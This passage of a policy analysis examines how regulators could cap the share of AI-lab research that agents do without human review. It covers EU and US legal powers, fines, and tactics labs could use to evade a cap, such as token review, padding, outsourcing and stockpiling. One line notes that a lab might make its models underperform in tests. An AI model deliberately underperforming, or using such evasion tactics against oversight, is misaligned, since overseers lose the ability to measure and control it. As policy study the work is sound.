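The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the voluntary compliance code lists loss of control as one of those risks. If the European Commission has serious, well-founded concerns about such a risk, it can demand that a company reduce the risk, or restrict the model's sale. The Commission could perhaps require more human review of automated research on this basis.

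That would stretch the law, however. The AI Act generally excludes research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and its preamble says that some purely internal uses also fall outside the rules. A lab's newest model, which may do much of the research, could therefore be the hardest for the Commission to regulate. A precise percentage would also be hard to justify as a response to one model's risks, because the share describes how the whole company works.

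The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other AI companies signed in September 2026, relies on voluntary action. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, and Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his own commitment to embedded evaluators. A signatory could adopt a cap as one of its internal controls, but the accord does not require a cap or create a legal penalty for breaking one.

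### Whether a US agency could impose a cap

No existing US statute clearly gives an agency the power to impose a national cap. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* noted in late 2025 that Congress had not even required commercial AI developers to test their models for safety. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that creating an agency that could compel audits may take an act of Congress. CAISI can write guidelines for automated research, but companies can ignore them.

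The president could try to use existing laws. In 2023, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to require reports about the largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Limiting how a company does research would be a much larger intervention than requiring reports, and companies would probably challenge it in court.

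Securities law offers a limited alternative. Regulators could pursue a listed company for misleading investors if it told them that it kept its autonomous share below 25% and knew this was false. But this would punish only the false statement, so a company that said nothing could automate as much as it liked.

Companies could also agree on a cap among themselves. AI Futures Project considers such agreements plausible for some of its proposals. But an agreement between competitors to limit research could violate antitrust law unless Congress or the courts allowed it. State governments could act sooner, though a company might respond by moving research to another state.

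Amodei's proposals would fill much of the gap in federal law. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated R&D, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The law he outlined in November would go further, letting authorities stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to society, as Mynavi News reported in Japanese in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). States could still adopt stricter rules in many areas.

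An agency with the power to stop a company from using a model internally could, in principle, allow that use on condition that the company keeps its autonomous share of research below a limit. Congress should grant this authority explicitly, because a court might otherwise decide that a power to stop dangerous models does not include setting a general ratio of human to automated work. The law would also need to define the share and give auditors access to the company's records.

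Such a law may not pass soon. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that the new Congress, with a Democratic majority, may be more willing to regulate AI development, but that Trump could veto the law.

### Fines, suspended releases and less compute

Fines for exceeding a cap would have to be large to deter labs. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The lab in the earlier review example needed another 3,500 hours of review a week to meet a 25% cap. At $250 an hour, that costs $875,000 a week, or about $45 million a year. A single $1 million fine would therefore cost the lab only slightly more than one week of the extra review.

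The AI Act's fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is more than compliance would cost.

A regulator could instead fine the lab for each piece of work over the limit. In the example, each review takes two hours and costs $500. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $1,000 per unreviewed contribution for review to be cheaper. This calculation assumes that the lab can find enough reviewers. A lab that expects a large lead from automation might pay a fine many times higher.

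Suspending releases would put more pressure on a company that depends on new products, and it doesn't require estimating what a violation is worth. It also harms customers who had nothing to do with the breach. If the suspension covers only public releases, the lab can keep using the new model for research and may even have more compute for it. A suspension meant to enforce a cap should therefore also cover internal use, except for the testing and security work needed to end the suspension.

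Reducing a company's research compute slows its work directly, and auditors can verify the reduction from cluster records. But like the compute floors, a general reduction doesn't necessarily lower the autonomous share. A more precise penalty would restrict only the compute that runs agents. In the review example, the restriction would have to limit agents to about 1,667 contributions a week. The regulator could keep it in place until the share was below the cap in two consecutive audits. This would correct the breach as well as punish it, although the company might use its remaining agent compute for the riskiest work.

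The law should punish hiding a breach more heavily than admitting one. If the penalties were equal, a lab that had exceeded the cap would lose nothing by deleting its logs. The law could reserve its largest fines for false records and retaliation against whistleblowers, and require a senior executive to certify each report, as US law does for companies' financial reports. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the AI rules. Under a cap, this liability would give a lab a reason to review its most dangerous work even when its autonomous share was well below the limit.

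## Ways to stay under a cap without automating less

A lab can lower its reported share without giving its agents less to do. It can reduce the amount of work counted as autonomous, inflate the total amount of research, move work outside the boundary of what counts, or do the work before the cap takes effect. It can also switch to fewer but stronger agents. Some of these tactics are fraud, but many would be legal unless the rule forbade them. AI Futures Project found similar loopholes in its own proposals, such as stockpiling training data or having outside firms produce it.

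| Part of the rule | Tactic | Visible trace | Best counter-rule | Cost of the counter-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Approve agents' work without reading it | Approvals within seconds and almost no rejections | Test reviewers with planted faults | Staff time, and a risk that a planted fault stays in |
| Numerator | Put a person's name on agents' work | One person submits more than anyone could write | Count work as an agent's unless records show that a person did it | Close monitoring of staff |
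| Numerator | Call an agent ordinary software | Scripts that call a model many times | Count any program in which a model chooses what happens next | Counts some harmless automation |
| Denominator | Split people's tasks and merge agents' tasks | People's tasks shrink while agents' tasks grow | Weight tasks by standard times | The agency must keep the times current |
| Denominator | Add trivial work | The total grows, but nobody uses the new results | Add an absolute limit on unreviewed work | Restricts labs that grow for good reasons |
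| Boundary | Move work to a supplier, an affiliate or another country | The lab brings in more data and code | Count outside work that goes into the lab's models | Auditors need other companies' records |
| Boundary | Move work to a product team or call it safety research | Projects change labels but not staff | Classify work by where the lab uses the result | Disputes over results with several uses |
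| Timing | Have agents do the work before the cap starts | Agent activity jumps before the start date | Count work when the lab first uses it | The lab must trace the origin of old data |
| Substitution | Use fewer but stronger agents | Agent-hours fall while output rises | Count human-equivalent hours | Someone must estimate the hours |

### Shrinking the numerator

Token review, meaning approval without enough attention or understanding to catch a fault, is tempting because real review is expensive. The example lab needs 200 reviews a week to meet a 50% cap on tasks. At $250 an hour, those reviews cost $100,000 a week if each takes two hours, and about $830 if each takes one minute.

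A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be checking good work. But if 2% of contributions contain a fault and a careful reviewer notices half of the faults, she should reject about five contributions in 500, and the chance that she rejects none is less than 1%. Planting faults is a faster way to detect careless reviewing, because a reviewer who notices half of them has only about one chance in 1,000 of missing ten in a row.

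A researcher can also submit an agent's work as her own. Suppose agents do 40 of a lab's 100 units of work autonomously. If researchers submit 20 of those 40 as their own, the lab's reported share falls from 40% to 20%. Bodkin and colleagues note that when people use AI on their own machines, a company can track it only through voluntary reporting, internal audits, close monitoring or software that guesses whether AI wrote something. They also warn of what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is accountable for a system she can't understand or control. A researcher who put her name on work she hadn't read would be in that position.

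A lab could also classify an agent as ordinary software, which is harder to judge. Suppose a script tries a new cut-off for the training-data filter every night, has a model compare the results, and keeps the version the model prefers. The lab could say that the script follows fixed steps, like the automatic searches over settings that researchers have run for years. But the model chooses which filter the lab uses, and nobody reviews the choice.

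### Token review in European law

European courts have already had to decide when human involvement in a decision is real. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee approve each decision. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), this works only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

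In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff in Kraków had investigated each case manually. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures of staff speaking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found the reviews were only a symbolic act. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, although a lower court had concluded the opposite (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

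A cap could put the burden of proof on the company in the same way. A lab that claims its staff review agents' work should be able to show cases where a review changed the result.

The SCHUFA case concerned a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played a determining role in the bank's decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in legal protection. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on a factual finding that banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The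 Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) applies the judgment to AI-based decisions more broadly.

By the same test, an agent's recommendation would count as the decision if researchers almost always followed it. This would catch teams that approve whatever the agent suggests, but also teams that carefully check a very good agent's recommendations. A lab could get around the test by rejecting a few minor recommendations every month.

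Companies quickly found ways to adapt to the SCHUFA ruling. Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa score must not be decisive for creditworthiness* quotes SCHUFA as saying that the vast majority of its customers could keep using its scores without changing their processes. Börsen-Zeitung's *The Schufa verdict is moderate, immoderate, substantial* reports SCHUFA's view that a lender could base a refusal on another negative factor, such as a recorded payment default. Mortgage lenders already look at salaries and assets, but companies that make many small consumer loans would need some "creativity" to fit the score into their decisions. A lab could similarly give its reviewers a checklist that includes the agent's recommendation as only one item, even if that recommendation still decides nearly every case.

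### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the danger of letting companies decide whether a rule on automation applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly audit for racial and gender bias and notify applicants. The law covers tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it. A tool meets the city's definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could therefore use identical software, but only one would be covered if the other said it gave slightly more weight to a manager's opinion.

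For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. After checks and replies from employers, 18 were found to have audit reports (5%) and 13 to have notices (3%). Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and 124 had no job openings in New York City at the time. Others may have published a report that the students couldn't find in the 30 minutes they had for each employer. The term "null compliance" means that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates.

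The few published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only 9 of their 386 ratios fell below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. But in a related study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools fall below 0.8, and several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A state audit later found the city's enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

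A cap could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring every lab to list all the systems that use a model in its research, including those it considers exempt, and to explain each exemption. Auditors should send their results directly to the agency so that a lab can't withhold an unfavourable one. The lists would be long and need constant updating, but without them the agency couldn't tell a lab that uses few agents from one that calls its agents something else.

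### Inflating the denominator

Suppose agents do 40 units of unreviewed work and people do 60, so the autonomous share is 40%. If the lab adds 60 units of trivial human work, the share falls to 40 out of 160, or 25%, although the agents do exactly what they did before. The amount of padding a lab needs to reach a cap c is

A / c − T

If agents do 40 of a lab's 100 units of research autonomously, the lab can meet a 25% cap by adding 60 units of padding, which is extra work that doesn't count as autonomous. A 20% cap takes 100 units, and a 10% cap takes 300. The lab may not need people to do this work, because agents could produce 60 units of minor edits for people to approve in bulk. If an hour of review covers five hours of work, the padding takes 12 units of people's time instead of 60. Padding would not help the lab meet an absolute limit on unreviewed work.

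If the cap applies to the number of tasks, the lab can lower its autonomous share without adding any work, by changing how it divides the work into tasks. The example lab's agents do 700 one-hour tasks a week and its people do 300 ten-hour tasks. Splitting each human task into ten lowers the autonomous share from 70% to 19%. Merging the agents' tasks into groups of ten has the same effect, and doing both lowers the share to about 2%.

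### Moving work across the boundary

Moving work elsewhere can lower the share as much as padding does. If the same lab does 100 units of work, 40 of them autonomous, and moves 20 of the autonomous units to a supplier, it reports 20 out of 80, or 25%. The supplier's agents could write training data, run experiments or build research software, and the lab would receive only the results.

Local Law 144 led to a small change of this kind. One employer in the *Null Compliance* survey said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. That was a legitimate way to comply, since the law protects applicants for those jobs. But a lab that moved its agents to another state and brought their results back would defeat the purpose of a cap. The law also places its duties on employers rather than software suppliers, although most employers lease their tools.

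The SCHUFA judgment suggests a better approach, because whether the law applied did not depend on how two companies divided the work. A cap could count all agdocument work that contributed to the lab's models or research software, wherever it was done. The agency would then need records from suppliers, some of them abroad, and the lab would need to know how its suppliers had produced what it bought. AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would be simpler to enforce, but under a share cap it could stop a lab from buying data that people had carefully reviewed. The ban also would not cover experiments or software.

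A lab can easily hide research in a product team because the team's work often has two uses. For example, the team's agents might improve a coding tool for customers that the lab's researchers then use to build the next model. This work would fall outside a cap that classifies work by the team's purpose, but would count if the cap classifies it by where the lab uses the result. The same problem arises when a cap exempts safety research and the lab labels the work that way.

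Bodkin and colleagues expect heavy compute use to expose large secret projects, since labs already track which projects use their compute. Small projects are less likely to be exposed this way. An agent could find a better training method in experiments that need little compute, and the lab could then present the method as a researcher's idea.

### Starting early and using stronger agents

A cap announced six months in advance gives a lab six months to stockpile agents' work. Its agents could generate training data, test thousands of ideas and write code for later use. If the cap counted only work done after the start date, the lab could use all of this without review. Counting work when the lab first uses it would prevent this, but the lab would have to trace the origin of years of old data. A reasonable compromise would be to count work at first use only if it was created after the announcement.

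If a cap applies to the yearly average, a lab can exceed it in some months and make up for it in others. Suppose the cap is 20% and the total amount of work is the same every month. A lab could leave 80% of its work unreviewed in the month before its main training run and 14% in each of the other months, for an average of 19.5%. The most unreviewed work would then fall in the month when mistakes could do the most damage. A monthly cap would prevent this, though auditors would have to check more often.

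Using fewer but stronger agents works best under a cap on hours worked. Suppose people work 3,000 hours and agents run for 3,000, but the agents take about 13 hours to do what a person does in one. If the lab replaces them with agents that do ten hours of human work per hour, and runs these for 300 hours, its autonomous share falls from 50% to 9%, while unreviewed work rises thirteenfold. Faster chips also lower the share. If the original agents ran twice as fast, they would finish the same work in 1,500 hours, and the share would fall to 33%.

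A lab may switch to a stronger model simply because it is better, so the agency couldn't treat every such change as evasion. The agency could adjust the value of an agent-hour whenever the lab adopts a new model, but that would give the lab another reason to make its models underperform in tests.

### Why some tactics need no bad faith

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Null Compliance* notes that this is especially likely near a decision threshold, which is where a lab that wants to automate as much as a legal cap allows would be. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, and only the adversarial one requires anyone to game the measure.

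In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, people who select for a good score also select for luck. Suppose a lab has 20 teams that all leave 30% of their work unreviewed, but the estimate for each team is typically off by about five percentage points. The team with the lowest estimate will appear to leave only about 21% unreviewed. If managers tell every team to copy its methods, the lab's true share won't change.

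The extremal variant occurs when a target pushes people into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Reviewed code may have had fewer faults than unreviewed code when people had time to read it. If a cap makes the same people review five times as much, they may try just as hard but notice much less. This is plausible because review has thinned in open-source projects.

In the causal variant, people change the measure without changing whatever made it useful. Labs where people do much of the research might have fewer serious faults because their managers are cautious. A careless lab that hires people for routine work to meet a cap could reach the same percentage without becoming more cautious.

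Punishing dishonesty would therefore not be enough to keep a cap useful. An agency would also have to check whether labs with lower shares have fewer serious faults, using evidence that plays no part in judging their compliance. Otherwise, the whole industry could report lower shares in good faith without becoming safer.

### Which denominators are cheapest to game

The table ranks the denominators by how hard it would be for the example lab to enlarge each one by 60%, starting with the easiest to game. An increase of that size is enough to turn a 40% share into 25%.

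| Rank | Denominator | Cheapest way to add 60% | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks | Split each of the 300 human tasks into three | Almost none |
| 2 | Consequential decisions | Add 12 minor decisions to the list of 20 | The agency's criteria for the list |
| 3 | Hours worked | Count more of the existing staff as researchers | Job and payroll records |
| 4 | Spending on agents and staff | Move other teams' salaries into the research budget | Audited accounts and tax rules |
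| 5 | Human-equivalent hours, using the agency's standard times | Have agents do 2,220 hours of trivial work and people approve it | About 440 hours of review a week |
| 6 | R&D compute | Run useless experiments that take 60 units | The lab needs the chips for real research |

Which measures are easiest to game depends on who controls the records. Human-equivalent hours would be nearly as easy to inflate as task counts if the lab's own model estimated them. Counts of consequential decisions would be the easiest to game if the lab wrote its own criteria, since it could easily add items to the list. Even a compute measure can be gamed if the lab can relabel computers that serve customers as research machines.

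R&D compute is the hardest total to inflate because 60 units is as much as the lab's agents and experiments use now. But a compute share also depends on the size of the main training run, so human-equivalent hours are still the better denominator. The agency can use compute as a check. If a lab reports 60% more research but its experiments use no more compute, auditors should look for padding first.
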